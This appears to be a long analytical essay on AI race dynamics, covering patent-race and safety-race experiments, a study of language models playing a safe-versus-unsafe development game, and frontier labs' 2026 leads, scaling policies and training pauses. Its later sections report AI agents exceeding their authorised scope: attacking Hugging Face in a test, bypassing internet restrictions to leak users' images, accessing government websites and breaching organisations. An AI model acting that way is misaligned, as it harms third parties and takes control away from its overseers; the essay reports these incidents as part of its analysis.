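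If the more worried firm instead believed the hazard was 1.2, it would slow down alone while it was ahead on the threshold. With a lead of 0.3, that would keep the frontier safe for 0.6 units of time, after which the more optimistic firm would determine how fast the frontier advanced.

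## Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can test whether people who are ahead, level or behind act as race models predict. Most experiments measure only how much effort people make. Fernández Domingos and Han also gave people a choice between speed and safety.

### Effort when ahead, level and behind

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested the 1983 race in which each firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at a much higher cost. They added a spillover that gave each player an extra step when both invested in a round. Random, anonymous pairs played ten races in each of eight sessions, and the experimenters varied the starting gap and the distance to the finish.

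As the theory predicts, average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among laggards. But in races with unequal starts, players still wasted money that they would have saved by playing the equilibrium strategy. They came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, so inexperience probably explains some of the gap between theory and behavior.

An earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (2002), gave the theory less support. It tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which progress depends partly on luck and the leader should make more effort than the laggard. Leaders did not invest more than laggards who were moderately far behind, and wider gaps did not leave the leader investing alone. Tied players invested more near the finish, as predicted, but investment also rose with progress more generally, which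 the theory doesn't explain. The results may differ from Kassab and Xie's because progress in their race is certain, so a player two steps behind can easily see that the position is hopeless.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two laboratory experiments on step-by-step innovation. The experimenters made competition fiercer by lowering the earnings of level players, which is what a higher k does in the one-step model. Level players then invested significantly more, and laggards invested less. Because the experimenters set the intensity of competition, these results are better evidence for the escape-competition and discouragement effects than the averages for British industries.

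Level players may also be the most willing to cooperate, at least at first. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose their research investment together or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This suggests that a pacing agreement between tied developers could break down if they believe the race is nearly over.

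### Risk-taking by rank

In those races, a laggard could spend more or less but could not choose a riskier kind of project. Weightlifters choose how much risk to take when they announce a weight before each attempt, so researchers can observe that choice separately from whether the lift succeeds. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that risk-taking rises and then falls with distance from the top of the provisional ranking, peaking among athletes just behind the leaders.

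This supports the idea that laggards gamble, but only when they are close enough for a gamble to work. Similarly, in the earlier example, a laggard four steps behind with one round left could not win even by gambling. Results from laboratory tournaments are broadly similar. In the studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward. None of this involves safety, since a failed lift does not harm a rival.

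### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points in each round, whatever the rival did.

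Playing unsafe put only the company itself at risk. A company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, while a company that lost faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, at the 60% maximum, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

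The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely at the 90% maximum than at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafe about 56% of the time at both maximums.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% maximum, and participants in that group played unsafe 64% of the time. The comparison is weak evidence that risk matters, because this group played months later and was 69% South African, compared with 23% for the group with the 60% maximum. The difference in unsafe play was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

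All the findings about position come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did not plan in advance. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. With a control for a participant's first choice, the coefficient on being one step further ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). Without that control, it is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant.

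Both coefficients describe only what happened after both companies had played safe. A positive interaction of 0.466 (p = 0.011) between the lead and the participant's own last unsafe move reverses the relationship. Adding up the coefficients from the first version gives the following:

| What happened in the last round | Odds of unsafe play for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | 26% lower |
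| Participant safe, rival unsafe | 7% lower |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | 19% higher |
| Both played unsafe | 23% higher |

Being ahead therefore went with safer play only when the participant had just played safe. After an unsafe move, being ahead went with less safe play, and this was the more common case because participants played unsafe more than half the time. In a simpler regression, where a lead has the same effect after every combination of moves, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafe (0.106, p < 0.1). The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, claims more than these results support.

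The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. If the rival had just played unsafe, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 times as high when the participant's own last move was safe and 2.7 times as high when it was unsafe. The coefficient was significant with the control for the first choice (p = 0.002) and without it (p = 0.001). The evidence was weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own overall level of unsafe play. In that regression, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the lead (p = 0.064) quite reached the usual threshold for significance.

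### Why position is hard to interpret in this game

Each extra unsafe choice added half a step, and nothing else could put a participant ahead of the rival, so the winner of every untied race had played unsafe more often than the loser. The researchers report this as a tendency in the data, but it follows necessarily from the rules.

The same feature affects the regressions. People who like playing unsafe tend to end up ahead and then keep playing unsafe, which could hide any caution that a lead produces. Controlling for the first choice should remove some of this bias, and it does make the coefficient on the lead more negative. The control can't remove all of the bias, because one choice is a poor measure of how someone tends to play.

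With these payoffs, a leader's incentive to slow down also depends on the maximum risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. When the maximum risk is 90%, a participant who plays unsafe once and safe eight times wins with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Playing safe throughout would bring a tie and 59 points. A second unsafe round would lower the expected total by 10 points, so the best plan is to take a narrow lead and then play safe. When the maximum risk is 10%, a second unsafe round would raise the expected total slightly, so a leader has no reason to stop playing unsafe.

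Unsafe play by participants who were behind is also ambiguous. A participant with no hope of catching up could collect an extra 1.4 points in every unsafe round without risk, because losers never suffered a setback. Some of the laggards who played unsafe may have been trying to catch up, and others may have just wanted the extra points.

### The same game played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Both researchers from the human experiment are co-authors. Each model played against a copy of itself. The comparison covers the first five rounds of 60 records per model and 340 records from people.

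The researchers also trained a statistical model for each group to predict its next unsafe choice from five facts about the race. The last two columns show how much of the prediction came from the gap and from the rival's last move:

| Player | Unsafe play, rounds 1–5 | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
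| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

Some of these weights are misleading. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival, a copy of itself, did the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicated which risk level applied. Copies that make the same choices also stay level, so there is no lead to respond to. GPT-5-nano has the largest weight on the gap, but it played unsafe so rarely that the statistical model could not identify those choices better than chance.

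Most of the language models also varied much less in their behavior than people did. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and people produced all eleven. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, both beginning with a safe round by each side. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its records fitted none of the common patterns. A similar average is therefore poor evidence that a model makes decisions the way people do.

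Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, though only with the two OpenAI models. They recorded whether each company was in front (or tied for first), in the middle or strictly last before each choice. Some prompts also described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks:

| Model and prompt | Unsafe when in front | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
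|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a description of an executive, GPT-5-nano played more safely when it was in front. When given a description of a risk-seeking executive, it played less safely when in front. The researchers suspect that the selection problem described above caused this reversal, since companies that more often play unsafe move to the front. GPT-5.4-nano played almost the same way in every position.

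Adding companies had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these figures can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

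The description of the executive mattered far more than rank. Across the models tested with all six descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no correlation with how often they played unsafe (r = −0.015).

It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. The main comprehension test covered a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of the race may respond to the wording of the prompt instead of its position in the race. These results are weak evidence of how companies will behave, but they are a good reason not to substitute language models for human participants.

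### From participants to AI developers

In the experiment, a setback hit only the company that played unsafe, so a laggard's unsafe play could never destroy the leader's earnings. This is the biggest obstacle to applying the human results to AI catastrophe. Suppose instead that the laggard's unsafe play could cause a setback for both companies, with the same probabilities as before. At the 90% maximum, consider a laggard who has played safe for eight rounds against a leader who has played unsafe twice. Playing unsafe in the ninth and final round would raise the laggard's expected earnings by about 5% and lower the leader's by about 10%. The laggard has no prize to lose, so even a shared disaster might not deter it. A leader who foresaw this might play differently from the leaders in the experiment. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, for example, a laggard's attempts push the leader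 into taking more risk.

The stakes were also tiny. The extra pay for an unsafe round was less than 3 pence, and the session took about 20 minutes. People may accept a large risk of losing £2 and still refuse a much smaller risk to their company or their lives. A company also makes decisions through executives, staff and investors, who can restrain each other or push each other to hurry. Professional advice might bring a company closer to equilibrium play, as practice did for Kassab and Xie's participants, but companies cannot practise a race to transformative AI.

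The response to a rival's last move seems more likely to carry over to AI development, because it doesn't depend on how anyone got ahead. But it does require developers to see what their rivals are doing. Participants saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas an AI company can see a rival's product releases more easily than its internal safety work. If developers copy what they believe their rivals are doing, a false rumour that a rival is cutting corners could have the same effect as a true one.

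A better test of how position in the race affects safety would give a randomly chosen participant a head start, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent races, and let unsafe play by either participant cause a setback for both. The lead would then no longer depend on earlier unsafe choices, so the experiment could measure whether a longer lead makes people more careful. Because losers could also suffer the setback, participants who had given up on winning could no longer gain from unsafe play without risk.

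## How frontier labs' leads and safety decisions compare with the models

Since early 2024, no AI developer has held a long public lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at just over three months.

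Some of those 17 changes were probably a company overtaking its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies, or roughly one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The top two models on the index in mid-November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the race models' terms, these two companies are nearly level, and most other developers are laggards.

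Trailing developers are months behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

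Two developers can look closer in a race model that measures the lead, Δ, in time than in one that measures it in capability. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months and by an average of 8 points on the index, but at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two measures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big release, a follower may be many points behind the best model even though it matches the best model of four months earlier.

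### Why public scores can misstate a lead

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI was already worried about what its model Astra could do, but customers did not begin to get access until 3 September. Anyone who judged OpenAI's position in August by its public models would have underestimated it. Anthropic has now paused the general release of new advanced models (CNN, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so its public scores may also fall behind its internal ones.

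Release schedules also affect how often the top place changes. Two companies with equally good research that released models in alternate months could swap places every month, although neither had a real lead. Some changes may be measurement error, since two models' scores can differ by less than the uncertainty in them. Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026 to estimate that uncertainty better.

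A score doesn't show how fast a company will move next, either. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A follower with much less computing power would need longer to close the same gap if the leader stopped, though one data centre is weak evidence about China as a whole.

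In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and could be applied to unreleased models (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. For now, a company's estimate of its own lead depends heavily on guesses about what its rivals have not disclosed.

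### Written rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks used to commit the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the commitment to delay depend on competitors:

| Anthropic's situation | Its commitment |
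|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
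| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It is level or behind, and some competitors are careless | None |

The policy covers the first three situations but not the fourth. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause but kept the option. Semafor and other outlets therefore overstated the change when they reported in February that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. On 2 April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover.

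The first row is close to a written version of the claim that a comfortable leader cuts corners less. Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and could stop once the lead was gone. But the rule applies only under demanding conditions. It covers highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that helped to double the pace of AI progress when further acceleration seemed likely. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that nobody else is about to build such a model. It could be ahead and still lack that evidence, because rivals are a few months apart and may not have disclosed their best models. The earlier objection to secrecy therefore applies here, since the commitment doesn't bind a leader that is unaware of its lead.

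Anthropic defends the change by citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, in Polborn's model, extra care by one player makes nobody safer. The argument is weaker if each careless developer adds a separate risk, because one developer's restraint then removes part of the danger whatever the others do.

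GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a higher capability threshold triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy may create a similar incentive, because a company that must delay when it clearly leads has a reason to doubt that its lead is clear.

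OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that their safeguards could depend on what other developers do, though not on their own position in the race. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

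Most of these rules therefore depend on what rivals do, and only one of Anthropic's depends on how far behind they are. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a rival's last move also predicted participants' choices more reliably than the lead did. Rules that depend on rivals' behavior can spread caution or carelessness. If another developer lowers its safeguards, OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI consider lowering its own, and a third company could then cite both to justify doing the same.

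### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, after two worrying developments that it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

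OpenAI was close to the front at the time and had a stronger model in reserve, so its behaviour fits the idea that a leader has time to be careful. But both reasons it gave concerned its own systems, and neither was that it had time to spare. A company that had fallen behind might also have stopped training after its agents broke into another company.

OpenAI's second pause came in September. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. The pause followed more incidents, in which an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training task, reached a public chatbot and leaked users' images. There had also been unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno reported around the start of December that it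 was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 17 November, however, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the top two models on Epoch's index. OpenAI had lost time, staff effort and probably revenue to the pauses, but it stayed near the front. The delays may have been short compared with its hidden lead, or work that the pause did not cover may have continued to improve its models.

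OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with customers waiting for capacity loses less by pausing training, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve them. That doesn't mean the shortage caused the pauses, but it makes it harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing.

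Anthropic's largest delay followed, when it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It is using the delay to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei calls the delays costly.

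According to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one led to the six-week delay. This makes it the best example of a near-level rival choosing to slow down, but other factors may have influenced the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's own models had breached three organisations during tests, and in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* the company described pausing some training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also announced the delay in an essay that proposed new legislation, and presented its actions as evidence that it believed in the proposals. Because it wanted strict rules, it had a reason to show that it could operate under them.

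Investors may have pushed the other way. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, less than two weeks before the announcement. Its market value was $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion afterwards. In race models, a developer usually has one set of preferences, but a listed company also has to satisfy shareholders, who may care more about the next product than about a disaster that would affect everyone.

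Meta was behind both companies when it delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay when he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The delay is evidence against the idea that laggards always cut corners. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has much to lose from a scandal and can survive a late model. In the earlier example of the last-round gamble, a laggard with a valuable existing business also preferred the steady option.

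These decisions also involve different kinds of restraint. Delaying a release loses the company sales and keeps a model away from the public, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Delaying training slows progress at the frontier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* counts only delays to training as pacing, and it assumes that undeployed models are harmless. That assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents did real damage when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If models can be dangerous before release, OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's pretraining delay are more relevant to catastrophic risk than Meta's decision or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

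### Appeals for a common pace

In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult. Soon afterwards, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI followed.

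Evaluators inside a company could shorten the time before rivals learn that it has stopped pacing. In the pacing models, a long delay in detection can undermine an agreement that firms would otherwise keep. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have only partly kept their commitment on evaluators. They have let evaluators in, but without the full access that employees have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Close rivals have the most to fear from a leaked research method, even though they also have the most to gain from watching each other.

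On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI can improve itself, and pace the frontier. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, but did not say who would enforce them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already planned a policy framework on the pace of development for 15 January 2027.

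OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful companies keep developing better models without a competitive disadvantage. It says it had to decide on its September pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This argument is close to Gan's reasoning about a common rule. The same proposals could also suit leading companies for less admirable reasons. A small competitor may find audits and embedded evaluators harder to afford, and a public call for rules commits a company to nothing if legislators don't act on it.

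Amodei also argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, and that a leading company can do this more effectively. But he accepts that leading also speeds up the field, a conflict that most race models leave out. The critic thezvi replies that a company has less reason to race for the lead if, as Amodei admits, it can influence safety practices from second place. In terms of the step-by-step model with customers, Amodei is claiming that safety attracts enough business and talent to offset the incentive to move fast. His evidence is his experience of recruiting, which is more convincing for practices that candidates can see than for precautions hidden inside a training run.

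Followers make it harder to tell whether the United States can slow down safely. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a slower American frontier would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse models and algorithms to steal. If so, a seven-month lead would give the United States more than seven months to respond, as in Gan's calculation for a follower that relies on copying. Neither argument establishes how much Chinese progress depends on copying, which matters more than the size of the lead.

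### Developers at the front and developers behind

Independent ratings seem to support the claim that leading companies take more care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, companies near the front of the field received higher grades than those further back. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies in the index a D or lower.

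The grades are weak evidence of how a longer lead would affect any of these companies. Anthropic's founders set up the company around safety, so it would probably have scored well whatever its position in the race. The Chinese companies face different laws and publish for a different audience, and the index gives credit for publishing safety policies. Written policies are also an imperfect guide to conduct. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could game a legal requirement to publish risk reports, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same.

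Safety decisions may also affect the size of a lab's lead. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, caution shortened its lead, which would hide any tendency of leaders to be careful. If caution instead attracted talented researchers, it may have helped Anthropic take the lead, and careful companies would tend to lead even if leading didn't make companies more careful.

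Comparing the same company at different times would remove some of the differences in culture and law. But companies set budgets and write policies for months or years, while the lead has changed hands about 12 times and lasts a few months at most. A company's safety spending in a given week therefore probably reflects decisions it made when it held a different position. A company that looked behind in public may also have been ahead in secret.

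The hardest problem is that the most advanced developers also have the most dangerous models. Only a company with a very capable system has to decide what to do when that system might be a critical cyber threat. OpenAI's pauses could reflect a leader's caution, or a company without a lead might have responded to the same danger in the same way. The pacing models treat the lead, Δ, and the frontier's distance above the safety threshold, D, as separate quantities, but at the front of the real industry they tend to change together.

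### Which predictions hold up

The 2013 model looks wrong if taken literally. Under it, closely matched rivals who dislike losing to each other should give up nearly all precautions, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up weeks of work for safety in 2026. Under its formula, a leader seven weeks ahead could spend up to seven weeks on precautions at full enmity, or fourteen at half. Anthropic's six weeks are within both limits, but they came on top of years of safety work, so the total is likely to be well above both.

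A model of a less decisive contest fits the frontier labs better. Companies have repeatedly lost the top place and regained it within months, so a small lead has not yet decided the race. Under those conditions, Emery-Xu and colleagues also predict that evenly matched rivals keep many of their precautions. Small leads may matter more if AI begins to do most AI research, because a company could then turn a small lead into a large one before its rivals caught up. Anthropic's commitments on leads apply to that situation, so nobody has yet seen how the company would act on them.

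Open-weight and Chinese developers have kept going while months behind, so the patent-race prediction that a laggard quits when it is slightly behind also fails here. Their persistence is consistent with the theory if second place still brings a reward.

Closely matched rivals are investing heavily, as the escape-competition effect predicts. But fast-growing revenue would encourage more spending even without a close rival, and the computing figures don't show how much went to safety. The figures are consistent with the claim that close competition leaves less safety work per advance, but they are weak evidence for it.

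OpenAI and Anthropic, which were nearly level, slowed down within a few months of each other. This resembles the pacing equilibrium, but neither appears to have slowed because the other did. OpenAI acted after security incidents and did not know what standards its rivals applied. Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn and attributes its later delay to its own safety standard. Altman and Brockman pointed back to the September pause when they answered Amodei's second essay. A company that slows down alone fits the pacing model better if it believes the danger is very high, because slowing is then worthwhile whatever its rival does. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or staff resignations could also lead a company to slow down, but the model does not include these motives.

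Two of the three hypotheses remain largely untested. GPT-4's year as the leading model is the only recent example of a comfortable lead, and Anthropic didn't publish its first Responsible Scaling Policy until about halfway through it. One company's behaviour in one year can't show how a long lead affects safety, or whether closely matched rivals are worse for it.

Gambling laggards would be difficult to spot. A company can skip a safety test without telling anyone, and a failed research gamble may leave no public trace. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also expect a dangerous gamble only if the laggard is both capable and strongly opposed to the leader winning. Meta's delay contradicts only the claim that every laggard is reckless. It would be more informative to know how many days each company spends testing a finished model before using or releasing it, and how far ahead it believed it was at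 the time. Embedded evaluators could collect both figures without revealing how the companies train their models.
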